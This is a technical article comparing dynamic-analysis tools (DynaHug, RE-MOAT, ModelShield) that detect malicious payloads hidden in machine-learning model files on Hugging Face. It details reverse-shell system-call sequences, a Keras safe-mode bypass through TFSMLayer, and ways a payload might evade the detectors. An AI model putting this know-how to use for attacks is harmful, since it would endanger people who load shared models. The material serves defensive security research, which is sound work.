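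eBPF avoids most of the switching that slows ptrace down, and Ali and Case note that the monitored program can't see it. However, a model can make thousands of calls in a short burst and fill the space reserved for the records. ModelShield empties that space continuously, which also preserves the trace if the model crashes. Ali and Case assume that the payload never gains control of the kernel. Their recorder runs in the same virtual machine as the model, so a payload that did gain control could interfere with the record without escaping.

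Linux also has seccomp, which checks each system call against a filter and can block the call. Digregorio and colleagues found that it gives too little context. It can't easily distinguish a model that opens its own weights from one that opens a password file, so it is more useful for blocking calls than for recording them.

Wrappers work at the framework level. A wrapper replaces a function such as `torch.load`, records each call, and then runs the original function. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier system, OSCAR, that monitors Python and JavaScript packages in a similar way.

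Digregorio and colleagues chose not to monitor from inside the framework because attackers can misuse the framework's own code. In one known attack, a model file turned off Keras's safe mode while Keras was loading it. ModelShield is less exposed because it uses wrappers to label activity and eBPF to record it. A payload that got around a wrapper would still leave its system calls in the trace.

| Recorder | What it records | What it misses | Can the payload notice? | Slowdown |
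|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sys.settrace` | Python code as it runs | Compiled code | Yes | High |
| strace and ptrace | System calls and their arguments | Anything done without a system call | Yes | Moderate, and higher with many calls |
| eBPF | System calls and their arguments | Anything done without a system call, and events lost in a burst | Not normally | Low |
| seccomp | Which system call the program made, with little context | File names and other details | Yes, if the filter refuses a call | Low |
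| Wrappers | Calls to chosen framework functions | Anything that goes around those functions | Yes | Low |

In Ali and Case's tests, ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and DynaHug took 3.5 seconds. These totals don't show which recorder is faster, because ModelShield also runs inference and works out what caused each call, while DynaHug stops after loading the model.

### A reverse shell beside an ordinary load

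The table below compares a harmless PyTorch load with a typical reverse shell. The second column includes the socket test that caused ModelTracer's false alarms. Nambiar and colleagues also recorded this test in a benign model. The last four steps of the reverse shell follow the order that Ali and Case give. A real trace would have many other calls between those shown.

| Step | Ordinary load | Reverse shell |
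|---|---|---|
| 1 | `openat` opens the model file | `openat` opens the model file |
| 2 | `read` reads the model | `read` reads the model and the payload |
| 3 | `newfstatat` checks a PyTorch source file | `socket` creates an endpoint for communication |
| 4 | `socket` creates an endpoint for communication | `connect` contacts the attacker's computer |
| 5 | `bind` attaches the endpoint to an address on the same computer | `dup2`, three times, redirects input, output and error messages to the connection |
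| 6 | `close` closes the endpoint | `execve` starts a command shell |

The `dup2` calls let the attacker use a command shell over the connection. A shell normally takes input from the user's keyboard and prints output on the user's screen, but after the three calls it takes input from the attacker and sends output back to them.

Both columns contain `socket`, but only the reverse shell contacts another computer and then gives it control of a shell.

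Real payloads don't always follow this order. Ali and Case published the trace of a reverse shell that someone had uploaded to Hugging Face as a language model. PyTorch opened the file and unpacked an archive inside it, which made a system library look up the computer's user accounts. The lookup might look like spying, but it was a routine part of unpacking. PyTorch then read the final 110 bytes of the pickle, which contained the payload. The payload started a command shell, and the shell opened the connection, so `execve` came before `connect`. The activity was spread over four processes, and a recorder that followed only the first would have missed the connection.

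The trace ends with two error messages, 34 and 56 bytes long. These are exactly the lengths of the two messages this kind of shell prints when a server at that address refuses a connection. The attacker's server was therefore probably not accepting connections at the time, so the trace shows a failed attempt to open a reverse shell.

### Keeping start-up activity out of the trace

RE-MOAT keeps the harmless socket test out of its traces by starting the libraries before it begins recording. It imports the framework, checks for a graphics processor, and does other setup that would otherwise happen during loading. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that they had to add about 20 such steps.

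RE-MOAT then marks the loading phase with signals, short notifications that Linux delivers to a program. The program sends itself one signal right before it calls the loading function and a different one right after. The recorder starts at the first signal and stops at the second. RE-MOAT marks inference the same way.

This removed the false alarm from the tweet sentiment classifier that ModelTracer had flagged, because the networking library had already run its socket test before recording began. But the method works only for libraries that the researchers know to prepare. If a model causes Python to import any other library, that library's start-up activity will still appear in the trace.

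### Giving the model an input

To observe a payload that runs only during inference, the researcher has to give the model the right kind of input. An image classifier needs an image of a certain size, while a language model needs a sequence of tokens, the numbers that stand for pieces of text.

ModelShield looks for this information in the model's configuration, which may give the type of model, the image size or the number of tokens it recognises. If the configuration is incomplete, ModelShield uses a default for the framework, or looks for familiar model names in the folder's name. A folder name containing "whisper", for example, suggests a speech model. ModelShield then generates a random image, token sequence, sound wave or table of numbers and runs the model on it.

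The researcher isn't interested in the prediction, so the input can be meaningless as long as it is close enough to the right form for the model to run. But a random input would probably not trigger a payload that activates only on a particular word or picture. OSCAR calls the functions in software packages with many generated inputs to try to trigger more behaviour, but doing this with a large model would take much longer.

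It is unclear how many malicious models a researcher would miss by skipping inference. Ali and Case place 19 of the 41 malicious models from their main scan in the execution phase, their name for inference. But the 19 include the reverse shell described above, which started while PyTorch was loading the file. ModelShield labelled the processes the shell started as execution, so the number of payloads that run only during inference is probably lower than 19.

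Running inference on every artifact also takes a lot of computation. RE-MOAT can record inference, but Digregorio and colleagues recorded only loading in their scan of 77,974 artifacts because they lacked the computing power to do more.

### Discarding the environment

A payload can leave changes in the test environment that affect the next test. One of the TensorFlow attacks that Digregorio and colleagues ran writes a Python file that later programs will load in place of a common library. If a researcher then tested another model in the same environment, the second model's trace could contain harmful behaviour caused by the first.

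ModelShield runs each model in a separate process, with limits on its memory, processor time, open files and child processes. Ending the process stops a frozen model but doesn't remove files the model has written. To remove those, the researcher has to delete the container or restore the virtual machine from a clean copy.

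## Can normal model behaviour be described well enough that anything else is suspect?

A trace lists what a model did, but someone still has to decide whether any of it was malicious. ModelTracer relied on a denylist of six terms, which raised false alarms and missed some payloads. The alternative, called anomaly detection, is to describe what benign models do and flag anything that departs from the description. It needs no list of known attacks, so it can catch new ones if they make the model behave unusually.

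In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the short sequences of system calls that a mail program made in normal use. Other programs produced sequences missing from the record, and so did attacks on the mail program.

Two of the 2026 systems apply this idea to models. Nambiar and colleagues train a statistical classifier, DynaHug, on the traces of benign models. Digregorio and colleagues define normal behaviour as a short list of permitted actions.

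### Why models might be easier to describe than other software

Anomaly detection has a reputation for false alarms because ordinary programs differ so much in what they do. A text editor may legitimately open any document on the disk, and a web browser may contact hundreds of computers. A description of normal behaviour broad enough to cover both would also cover most attacks.

Digregorio and colleagues argue that models behave much alike, because a model does nearly everything it does to the computer through its framework's code. Whether a PyTorch model identifies birds or writes poetry, PyTorch opens a file, reads it and puts numbers into memory. The system calls are much the same even when the numbers differ. The researchers therefore treat a model as a variation on its framework, and expect one description to fit every model that the framework handles in a given phase.

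Nambiar and colleagues make the narrower assumption that models built for the same task should behave alike. They borrow this idea from research on Android apps. If they are right, a researcher needs a separate description of normal behaviour for each task.

Neither group claims that every model is typical. The best evidence that models behave alike is that RE-MOAT raised no false alarms on 77,974 hub artifacts, though the scan excluded models that needed extra software.

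### How DynaHug learns from benign models

Nambiar and colleagues trained DynaHug separately for text generation, text classification and feature extraction, in which a model turns data into numbers for another program to use. For each task, they went through the same steps:

1. Collect the 2,000 PyTorch models with the most likes on Hugging Face, leaving out any that the hub's scanners call unsafe.
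2. Load each model in a Docker container while strace counts its system calls.
3. For every system call that Linux offers, note whether the model used it (its presence) and how many times (its frequency).
4. Divide each value by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies among the training models, so that calls made thousands of times don't swamp the rest.
5. Train a classifier on the results.

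To test a new model, they load it in the same way and give its counts to the classifier.

Nobody checked all the training models by hand. The researchers assumed that well-liked models are rarely malicious. This seems reasonable, but the benign examples could include a payload that the hub's scanners missed.

A detector that learns normal behaviour from examples avoids one of ModelTracer's sources of false positives. If many of the benign models it learns from trigger the harmless socket test, it treats the test as normal. DynaHug, which learns this way, correctly passed a benign model that ModelTracer had flagged because of the socket test.

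### The one-class support vector machine

DynaHug's classifier is a one-class support vector machine, which learns from one kind of example and draws a boundary around it. An ordinary support vector machine learns a boundary between two kinds. The one-class version suits model hubs, where benign models are plentiful and malicious ones are rare.

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, set out to find a simple region that would contain most new examples from the same source, leaving out only a share *ν* chosen in advance. In the standard form of the method, training means finding the values of *w*, *ρ* and *ξᵢ* that

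minimise ½‖*w*‖² + (1 / (*νn*)) Σ *ξᵢ* − *ρ*

subject to *w* · Φ(*xᵢ*) ≥ *ρ* − *ξᵢ* and *ξᵢ* ≥ 0, for every training model *i*.

The classifier then judges a new model *x* by the sign of a score:

*f*(*x*) = sign(Σ *αᵢ k*(*xᵢ*, *x*) − *ρ*), where *k*(*xᵢ*, *x*) = exp(−*γ*‖*xᵢ* − *x*‖²)

A positive score means benign and a negative one means malicious.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | Number of training models |
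| *xᵢ*, *x* | Scaled counts for training model *i*, and for the model under test |
| Φ | A function that moves the counts into a space where a flat boundary can do the work of a curved one |
| *w* | The direction that the flat boundary faces |
| *ρ* | The threshold a model must reach to count as normal |
| *ξᵢ* | How far training model *i* falls short of the threshold, or zero if it reaches it |
| *ν* | The largest share of training models that may fall short |
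| *αᵢ* | The weight of training model *i* in the comparison |
| *k* | The similarity of two models, from 1 (identical counts) down to 0 |
| *γ* | How quickly similarity falls as the counts move apart |

A small ½‖*w*‖² keeps the boundary simple. Subtracting *ρ* rewards a high threshold, which tightens the boundary around the benign models. The sum adds a penalty for each training model left outside, which is heavier when *ν* is small.

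The weights *αᵢ* add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the new model's similarity to the training models, minus the threshold. Most of the weights are zero, because the boundary depends only on the training models that lie on or outside it.

In the settings Nambiar and colleagues published with DynaHug's code, *γ* is 0.1 and *ν* is 0.01 for both text tasks. They trained on 80% of the 2,000 models, and with this *ν*, at most about 16 of those 1,600 could fall outside the boundary.

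The choice of *ν* also largely determines how many false alarms to expect. If new benign models resemble the training models, about 1% of them should fall outside too. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 and the lowest worked best, so an even lower value might have worked better.

### How DynaHug did in its own tests

The main results are F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are:

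F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Task | Benign models flagged | Real malicious models caught | Injected models caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 25 of 25 | 1,986 of 2,000 | 0.9963 |
| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 4 of 4 | 1,985 of 2,000 | 0.9893 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 13 of 17 | 1,994 of 2,000 | 0.9930 |

These scores are excellent, but they come mostly from the injected models, which the researchers made because real malicious models are scarce. For feature extraction, DynaHug caught 13 of the 17 real malicious models, or 76%, although the study reports that it caught at least 92.8% of them for every task. The four misses barely affect F1 because the 17 are scored together with 2,000 injected models.

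Nambiar and colleagues made the injected models by taking 1,000 benign models for each task and producing two malicious versions of each. The first version contained one of 64 payloads from malicious models that Zhao and colleagues had found on Hugging Face. Most of these were proof-of-concept payloads, so the second version contained one of 20 more realistic payloads, such as reverse shells and commands that collect information about the computer. These 20 run through obscure packages from PyPI, Python's public software library. Denylists tend to leave such packages out. The researchers checked that each altered model still loaded and that its payload worked.

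The 2,000 injected models for each task therefore contain only 84 different payloads. They are useful for testing whether DynaHug can recognise the same attack in many different models. In the text-generation test, all 14 injected models that DynaHug missed carried PyPI payloads.

The classifier was trained only on benign models, but the researchers chose its settings by testing candidates on a validation set that was half malicious. They needed a set like this because one-class support vector machines usually need tuning, according to the developers of ELKI, a data-mining library, who report mixed results with them. But the validation set for text generation included 12 of the 25 real malicious models, along with models from the same injected collection, so some of the attacks in DynaHug's test were not new to it.

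About half the models in each test were malicious, which makes precision and F1 far higher than they would be on a hub. Nambiar and colleagues counted 98,414 text-classification models on Hugging Face. If DynaHug could load them all and flagged benign ones at the same rate as in the test (1.4%), it would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms. For text generation the rate was only 0.05%, but that may be unusually low. In a smaller test on 200 benign models drawn from the 2,000 most liked, the same classifier flagged four, or 2%. The less popular models in the main test may be more alike, since many people upload slightly altered copies of a few well-known models.

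### Which parts of DynaHug matter

Nambiar and colleagues also changed DynaHug's inputs to see which ones it needed. They tested each version on the same 2,025 benign and 2,025 malicious text-generation models.

| Input to the classifier | Benign models flagged | Malicious models missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence and frequency (the standard version) | 1 | 14 | 0.9963 |
| Frequency only | 1 | 14 | 0.9963 |
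| Presence only | 0 | 339 | 0.9086 |
| Presence, frequency and pairs of successive calls | 33 | 1 | 0.9917 |
| The same, plus pairs labelled by process | 51 | 1 | 0.9873 |
| Pickle opcodes instead of system calls | 2,025 | 0 | 0.6667 |
| Pickle opcodes and system calls | 1 | 14 | 0.9963 |

Call frequency accounts for nearly all of the result, and adding call presence didn't change it. Pairs of successive calls, which are closer to what Forrest and colleagues used, caught all but one of the malicious models but raised 32 more false alarms. A hub might prefer fewer false alarms and a cautious company might prefer fewer misses, so F1 isn't enough to decide which version is better.

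When the classifier was given pickle opcodes, it flagged every model. This seems to show only that counting opcodes is a poor way to find a payload, which may add just a handful to a file that already has thousands. Nambiar and colleagues take the result as evidence that dynamic analysis beats static analysis, but static scanners look at which functions the file refers to.

The evidence for sorting models by task is weak. Without sorting, DynaHug flagged 9 of 200 benign models, compared with 4, 7 and 5 for the three tasks. A difference of a few models in 200 could easily be chance. The small difference fits Digregorio and colleagues' view that the framework matters more than the task. If they are right, a hub could use a single classifier for all its PyTorch models.

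### What the classifier has learned

The system calls that contributed most to DynaHug's malicious verdicts were `set_robust_list`, `clone` and `futex`, none of which opens a file or contacts another computer. `clone` creates a new thread or process. A new thread normally uses `set_robust_list` to tell the kernel where it keeps track of its locks, and `futex` makes threads wait for one another.

DynaHug detects a real feature of these payloads. A sensible explanation is that a payload has to create a process to run a command, while loading a model seldom requires one. The version that records only whether each call appears also caught 1,686 of the 2,025 malicious models without flagging any benign ones, so most of the payloads must have changed which calls appeared in the trace as well as how often they appeared.

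But the same calls also depend on the computer. Numerical libraries often start one thread for each processor core, and the number of `futex` calls can change between runs with thread timing. Nambiar and colleagues used Docker because traces vary with the environment. A container keeps the software the same, but the number of cores can still differ between machines unless the researcher sets a limit.

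The scaling step may make this worse, because an extra thread could count for more than a connection to a stranger's computer. In a hypothetical case, the number of `clone` calls, which start threads, has a standard deviation of 0.2 among the training models. One extra call then moves a model five units away from the others, which cuts its similarity to exp(−0.1 × 25), or 8%. If no training model ever used `connect`, the standard deviation for that call is zero, and the software library that DynaHug uses for scaling divides by one instead. A single `connect` call then moves the model one unit in frequency and one in presence, so its similarity is still exp(−0.1 × 2), or 82%.

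An attacker might exploit this with a payload that reads a private key and sends it out without starting a new process, which would add only a few calls to the trace. DynaHug might still catch it, but tests dominated by commands and shells provide little evidence of that.

DynaHug caught all 1,000 text-generation models that contained payloads from a set of 64 found in real malicious models. This is another puzzle, because one of the 64 only prints a greeting, which adds very little to a trace. The classifier may have detected the extra output or some side effect of rewriting the file. A control test could separate the two by inserting an instruction that does nothing and checking whether DynaHug still flags the model.

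### Delayed, staged and sandbox-aware payloads

In an appendix, Nambiar and colleagues tested four stealthier attacks. One checked for a debugger or virtual machine, one downloaded its harmful code in stages, one disguised its code, and one waited before acting. DynaHug flagged all four. ModelTracer missed the payload that checked for a virtual machine, because the check used `openat` and `read`, which are not among ModelTracer's six terms. DynaHug detected that the model had made more of these calls than usual.

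Encouragingly, a payload can be detected because it checks whether it is being observed. But the study tested only one example of each technique, and all four examples used the same PyPI package. A payload that made the check with fewer calls, or waited until the recording had ended, might go undetected. The study's threat model also assumes that attackers don't try to evade debuggers.

### How MOAT writes the boundary down

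Digregorio and colleagues call their general design MOAT, and RE-MOAT is the version they built for Linux. RE-MOAT checks each system call against a list of permitted actions and reports any call that isn't on the list, instead of comparing the model with thousands of examples. It applies the same list whether the call came from the framework or from code hidden in the model, because an attacker can use either.

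An action is a system call together with the details that show its effect. The same call can be routine or dangerous depending on these details:

| System call | Detail | Action |
|---|---|---|
| `openat` | The model's own file, for reading | Reading a file in the model's folder |
| `openat` | The computer's list of user accounts, for reading | Reading a file elsewhere on the system |
| `mmap` | No file attached | Reserving memory |
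| `mmap` | A file attached | Using that file |
| `clone` | Marked as a thread | Creating a thread |
| `clone` | Not marked as a thread | Creating a process |

In Digregorio and colleagues' notation, 𝒜 is the set of all possible actions and 𝒜_exp is the set expected from a framework in a given phase. Everything else is unexpected:

𝒜_unexp = 𝒜 \ 𝒜_exp

They assume that 𝒜_unexp contains all malicious actions, and they try to make it as small as possible while keeping that true. An 𝒜_exp that is too narrow causes false alarms on benign models, while one that is too broad lets attacks go undetected.

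They call the list for each framework and phase an execution boundary. The one for loading a PyTorch model, in outline, permits the process to:

- read files in the Python installation and the model's folder;
- change files in the temporary locations that PyTorch uses for loading;
- write to the screen;
- change its own settings;
- ask for the time.

It doesn't permit network connections or new processes, so a reverse shell breaks the boundary as soon as it creates a socket.

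The Keras boundaries are longer. They let Keras run `uname`, a program that reports what kind of system it is on, and read a few named system files. The TensorFlow boundary also includes files that describe the processor. The researchers wrote five boundaries, with separate ones for loading and inference in both PyTorch and Keras, and one for inference in TensorFlow. Each has between 4 and 21 entries, and many entries recur, so there are only 27 different ones. Such short lists are good evidence for the uniformity argument, since a boundary for web browsers would be much longer.

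The boundaries don't cover training, and they can't stop harm that involves only permitted actions. For example, a payload that runs an endless loop might freeze the program without making a forbidden system call.

### How analysts decide what to permit

To find out what benign models do, Digregorio and colleagues generated 600 of them, 100 in each of six groups. The three PyTorch groups were complete models, weights for custom architectures, and weights for models from Torchvision, PyTorch's image library. The other three were Keras models in the newer format, Keras models in the older HDF5 format, and TensorFlow SavedModels. They then ran about 1,000 models from Hugging Face to exercise parts of the frameworks that the generated models might not have used.

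RE-MOAT recorded every action, and an analyst reviewed each new kind before adding it to a boundary. The analyst had to find out why the action happened and whether an attacker could abuse permission to do it. If allowing a whole folder seemed too broad, the analyst could permit individual files instead. Start-up activity needed no entry if the researchers could make it happen before recording began.

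This review is an important difference from DynaHug's training. If one of the 1,000 models from the hub had been malicious, the analyst could have noticed that it opened a shell. A classifier trained on that model would have learned the shell as part of normal behaviour, though a rare example would have had little effect. Digregorio and colleagues also set the boundaries before they tested any malicious models, so the attacks did not influence where the boundaries were.

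The system's designers estimate that an experienced analyst needs between 10 minutes and 3 hours to review a new action. Supporting a new framework takes one to two working days for someone with at least three years' experience in machine learning and systems security. A boundary with 21 entries would take almost eight working days at 3 hours each, so most reviews must be near the short end of the range. Somebody new to the system would probably be slower than the designers estimate.

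### Thirty-one attacks, four of them through an undisclosed weakness

Digregorio and colleagues assembled 31 proof-of-concept attacks to test whether the boundaries would stop attacks that nobody had prepared for. Four were the published TensorFlow attacks that Ali and Case also ran. Another 22 exploited seven known Keras vulnerabilities, and one exploited a known PyTorch vulnerability. The researchers installed old framework versions or turned off protections so that the attacks would work. RE-MOAT had no rules for specific vulnerabilities, so the test approximated running each attack before its vulnerability was discovered.

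The remaining four attacks used a Keras weakness that was not yet public. The researchers had found it while building the boundaries, when they investigated unexpected behaviour in some benign Keras models. The cause was TFSMLayer, a Keras layer that loaded a separate TensorFlow SavedModel even in safe mode. An attacker could therefore put the payload in the SavedModel and let Keras load it. When the researchers reported this, the Keras developers confirmed it and said they already knew.

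The weakness has since become public. *CVE-2026-1462 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the same flaw in Keras 3.13.0. *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), gives its publication date as 13 April 2026.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks. Three vulnerabilities were too limited for a complete attack, so the researchers carried out as much of one as they could. The attacks get into the computer in many ways but have only four goals: stealing a private file, revealing the victim's internet address, planting a Python file that other programs will load, and gaining access to a command shell. All four require the model to use the network or to touch files well outside its own folder, which the boundaries forbid.

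A result of 31 out of 31 is expected given the boundaries. It shows that a defender doesn't need to know how an attacker got in if the attacker then does something a model has no reason to do. This is an advantage over a scanner that needs a new rule for each vulnerability. The test is weaker evidence about attackers who know what the boundaries permit and try to stay within them.

### Maintaining a learned boundary and a written one

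DynaHug needs little human effort to update. Someone collects 2,000 popular models for a task, loads them, and trains the classifier again. Ali and Case measured an average of 9.6 seconds per model, so analysing 2,000 would take a little over five hours, plus download time. But each task has its own classifier, and if the developers choose the settings as they did before, they also need malicious examples.

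RE-MOAT needs a skilled analyst, but perhaps not often. Digregorio and colleagues used the same boundaries for PyTorch 2.5.1 and 2.9.1, and for Keras 3.8 and 3.12. The ten libraries they added for a smaller test required no new boundary entries, but the researchers did have to update the part of RE-MOAT that starts libraries in advance, so adding libraries still took some maintenance.

RE-MOAT and DynaHug differ most in the information they give an analyst investigating an alarm. RE-MOAT reports the forbidden action and its details, such as an attempt to read a private key, and the analyst can usually see what is wrong from the path. The researchers also came across the TFSMLayer weakness this way. DynaHug's classifier returns a verdict and a score. Additional software can show which counts influenced the result, but a high number of `futex` calls doesn't explain what the model was doing,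 so the analyst would have to go back to the full trace.

Nambiar and colleagues also gave filtered traces of the text-generation models to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a language model that can explain its verdicts. It flagged 12 of the 2,025 benign models and missed 221 of the 2,025 malicious ones. That was less accurate than DynaHug, but GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model and a newer one might do better.

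A change of environment can cause false alarms in either system. Forrest and colleagues expected each record of normal behaviour to be specific to a software version, a configuration and even the habits of the computer's users. RE-MOAT's boundaries contain exact file paths, and another version of Linux may keep the same system library in a different folder. The different path would cause a false alarm on every Keras model, but the alarm would show which file caused it, and the analyst could fix the problem by adding one entry.

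When Ali and Case ran DynaHug on other researchers' models, it flagged every file, benign or malicious. They blame the training data, which came only from text-generation models. In another test, DynaHug gave every model the same score, including a benign PyTorch model that it should have been able to classify.

The formula for *f*(*x*) suggests how this could happen. If a model's counts are far from those of all the training models, every similarity *k* is close to zero, and the score before taking its sign is about −*ρ*. A reverse shell and a harmless text classifier would then get about the same score. An unfamiliar task or a different version of Python could move the counts that far. Running some of the original training models on the new computer would help to show which was responsible, because if DynaHug flagged them too, the cause would be the environment.

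## Can each action be traced back to the model that caused it?

DynaHug and RE-MOAT assess all activity that occurs while they record a model, whatever caused it. Ali and Case designed ModelShield to look for the cause of each action. It labels each system call with the operation running at the time, such as loading the model, then searches the labelled calls for sequences typical of an attack.

They call the labelling "attribution" and present it as their main advance over earlier tools. The labels are less specific than that word suggests, because they show that a call happened while a model was loading, but not whether the model or the framework was responsible.

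### Why a system call doesn't reveal its cause

The thousands of system calls that follow one `torch.load` command come from several sources. PyTorch reads the file, and the dynamic linker finds and connects the shared libraries that programs need. Software for the graphics card starts up, and other Python packages may run start-up code. If there is a payload, it may add only a few calls.

The kernel can record which process and thread made each call, but an `openat` call from PyTorch looks the same as one from a payload. Even the file name doesn't always show which of them made the call. For example, frameworks read `/proc/cpuinfo`, which describes the processor, to find out what the hardware can do, but an attacker may read it to learn about the victim's computer.

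Frameworks also divide their work among threads and child processes. TensorFlow keeps a pool of threads and gives them new tasks as they become free, so one thread may work on several unrelated tasks in turn. A child process gets a new process ID, so a recorder has to track which process started it.

### How ModelShield labels a system call

ModelShield combines wrappers around framework functions with eBPF programs in the kernel. Labelling works as follows:

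1. A test program calls a loading function such as `torch.load`, which ModelShield has replaced with a wrapper.
2. The wrapper writes an identifier and the current phase, loading, into a table in the kernel, under the number of the current thread.
3. The wrapper runs the original function on the same thread.
4. Whenever that thread makes a system call, an eBPF program looks up the thread's number and adds the identifier and phase to the record.
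5. When loading finishes, the wrapper examines the new model and wraps the functions it offers for inference, such as `generate`.

Step 5 lets ModelShield label inference even if a model has functions that its designers didn't anticipate.

A label attached to one thread would be lost when the work moved to another, so an eBPF program copies the label to each new thread or process that a thread creates. Because the threads in a pool already exist, ModelShield instead intercepts the Python function that gives them tasks and relabels each thread before its next task begins.

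A new process can make system calls before its label arrives. ModelShield records these calls without a label and then tries four sources, in this order:

1. a table of the tasks given to pool threads;
2. the label of the parent process, from a family tree of processes;
3. a table of labels that the wrappers keep for each thread;
4. the label of the model under test.

The last source always provides an answer. This is sensible because ModelShield ignores unrelated programs, so any call that reaches it came from the model's process or one of its descendants. But as a result, ModelShield never classifies a call in those processes as unrelated to the model.

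### What the labels can and cannot separate

The labels show whether a call happened during loading or inference, and whether it came from the model's processes or something else on the computer, but not whether the model or its framework made it. For example, if PyTorch and a payload both open a file during the same `torch.load` command, both calls get a loading label.

One published TensorFlow attack contacts a server to reveal the victim's internet address. ModelShield correctly flagged the model as malicious, but listed theft of hardware information as one of the reasons, because the process had read `/proc/cpuinfo` and later sent data to the server. Digregorio and colleagues list that file among those TensorFlow may read during ordinary inference. Most likely TensorFlow read the file and the attack only opened the connection, so that reason was probably wrong.

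The labels are better at following a payload from one process to another. In the trace of the reverse shell disguised as a language model, ModelShield linked all four processes to the original loading command. Other recorders can do some of this. For example, strace can follow child processes.

Ali and Case did not test ModelShield without the labels, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy depends on them.

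### How ModelShield recognises an attack

ModelShield next divides the calls into a loading stream and an inference stream, and translates each call into a more general action. For example, `open` and `openat` both become "open a file". It compares each stream with 195 patterns, which are ordered lists of actions. A step in a pattern can require a particular file or setting, and some steps are optional.

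ModelShield goes through each stream of calls once. For every pattern, it keeps a pointer to the next unmatched step and moves the pointer forward when a matching call appears. The work grows in proportion to the number of calls multiplied by the number of patterns. With 195 patterns, a stream of 5,000 calls would need at most 975,000 comparisons. Classification took a median of 0.16 seconds per model in Ali and Case's tests.

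The patterns fall into eight classes:

| Class | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of sensitive information | 83 | Read a private key, connect to another computer, send data |
| Backdoor or persistence | 21 | Add the attacker's key to the file that controls who may log in |
| System manipulation | 34 | Delete a system log |
| Malicious code execution | 15 | Start a command shell |
| Cryptojacking (using the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency) | 7 | Start a mining program and connect to a mining service |
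| Remote control | 16 | Open a reverse shell |
| Ransomware | 8 | List a folder, write encrypted copies of its files, delete the originals |
| Privilege escalation | 11 | Switch to the administrator's identity |

Ransomware may repeat the same few actions on thousands of files, so a fixed-length pattern describes this behaviour poorly. ModelShield therefore also looks for repeated cycles, such as opening, reading and writing one file after another.

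Ali and Case map each class to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, each with its own code. Analysts can use the codes to compare ModelShield's alarms with those of other security tools.

The theft class has by far the most patterns, but only one of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's main scan matched any of them, while 30 matched a code-execution pattern. Some code-execution patterns have a single step, such as starting a command shell.

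Separating the phases can make a theft that spans both harder to identify. If a payload read a private key during loading and sent it during inference, the read would appear in one stream and the transmission in the other. ModelShield might still flag the connection, but it might not identify what the payload had stolen.

### A stolen key and an ordinary download

Long patterns can also match unrelated calls that happen to occur in the right order. Ali and Case give the example of a model that reads `/etc/hosts`, a system file that matches computer names with addresses, and separately connects to a server to download weights. Together, these actions could look like someone stealing the file.

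ModelShield reduces such mistakes by requiring some steps to share a file or socket. A read must involve the file that the process opened, and a send must use the socket that made the connection. The number of bytes sent must also be plausible for a copy of the file.

The table below compares a theft with the harmless download. The byte counts are hypothetical.

| Step in the pattern | Theft | Ordinary download |
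|---|---|---|
| Open a sensitive file | Opens a private key | Opens `/etc/hosts` |
| Read the same file | Reads 2,600 bytes | Reads 200 bytes |
| Connect to an outside computer | Connects socket 7 to the attacker's server | Connects socket 7 to a server that stores weights |
| Send a plausible number of bytes on the same socket | Sends 3,468 bytes | Sends a request of 1,500 bytes |
| Result | Match | No match |

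The attacker in this example encodes the key in Base64, which represents data as plain text and makes it about a third longer. The 2,600-byte key would become about 3,467 bytes, which is consistent with the number of bytes sent. ModelShield also allows for hexadecimal encoding, which doubles the length, and for the extra text that web requests add.

A pattern for stealing passwords or keys would fail to match the ordinary download at the first step, because `/etc/hosts` contains neither. A pattern for stealing system settings could match until the last step, where the byte count would rule out the download because the request is 7.5 times as long as the file.

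The byte count is the weakest of the three links. If the hosts file had been 1,100 bytes long, a Base64 copy would have been about 1,468 bytes, and the harmless request would have looked like a theft. The check can also miss a real theft if the attacker changes the size of the data by more than ModelShield allows for.

Linking actions to a model doesn't keep every benign model that uses the network from being flagged as malicious. In the TensorFlow tests, opening a socket and connecting to an outside address were enough to match a remote-control pattern. An ordinary download would seem to match it too, unless ModelShield checks something else about the connection.

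Ali and Case say that reading a sensitive file should trigger an alarm only if a harmful action follows. As an exception, their published patterns flag a process that reads credentials, such as keys and passwords, during inference, even if no harmful action follows. This is a good use of the phase label, because a model already in memory has little reason to open a private key.

### Asking a language model to find new patterns

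ModelShield can recognise only attacks that match its patterns. To find others, Ali and Case gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the traces of 10,000 Hugging Face models that ModelShield had judged benign, along with a description of normal behaviour and of the eight classes. They asked it to flag anything that fitted neither, and a person reviewed the models it flagged.

GPT-5.5 found one malicious model that ModelShield had missed. The model's payload ran `touch`, a Linux program that can create an empty file. Ali and Case added a pattern for it to the code-execution class, which brought the total to 195.

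They include this model among the 41 from their main scan, although the patterns did not flag it at first. It is also a borderline case, because creating an empty file does no obvious damage, and in another test they treated payloads that directly wrote harmless files as showing no malicious behaviour.

If missed attacks were equally common among the other 95,000 Hugging Face models in the scan, there would be nine or ten more. This estimate is very uncertain because the rate is based on one model, and GPT-5.5 may also have missed some attacks.

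GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms. Python finds a module to import by searching a list of folders. One benign model caused Python to search the list twice, and GPT-5.5 reported with high confidence that the file contained hidden import commands. Ali and Case don't give the total number of false alarms, so it's hard to tell how much work the reviewer had to do.

Language models have made similar mistakes with ordinary software. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign Windows programs to Google's Gemini 3. It flagged 96.2% of the malicious programs, but also 8.8% of the benign ones. It flagged one benign program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings.

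They then asked Gemini to write this suspicion as a rule, and ran it on 7,006 benign programs. It matched 158 of them, or 2.3%, so the behaviour was a poor sign of malice. They tested 13,998 of Gemini's rules in this way and kept 8,648, none of which matched a benign program.

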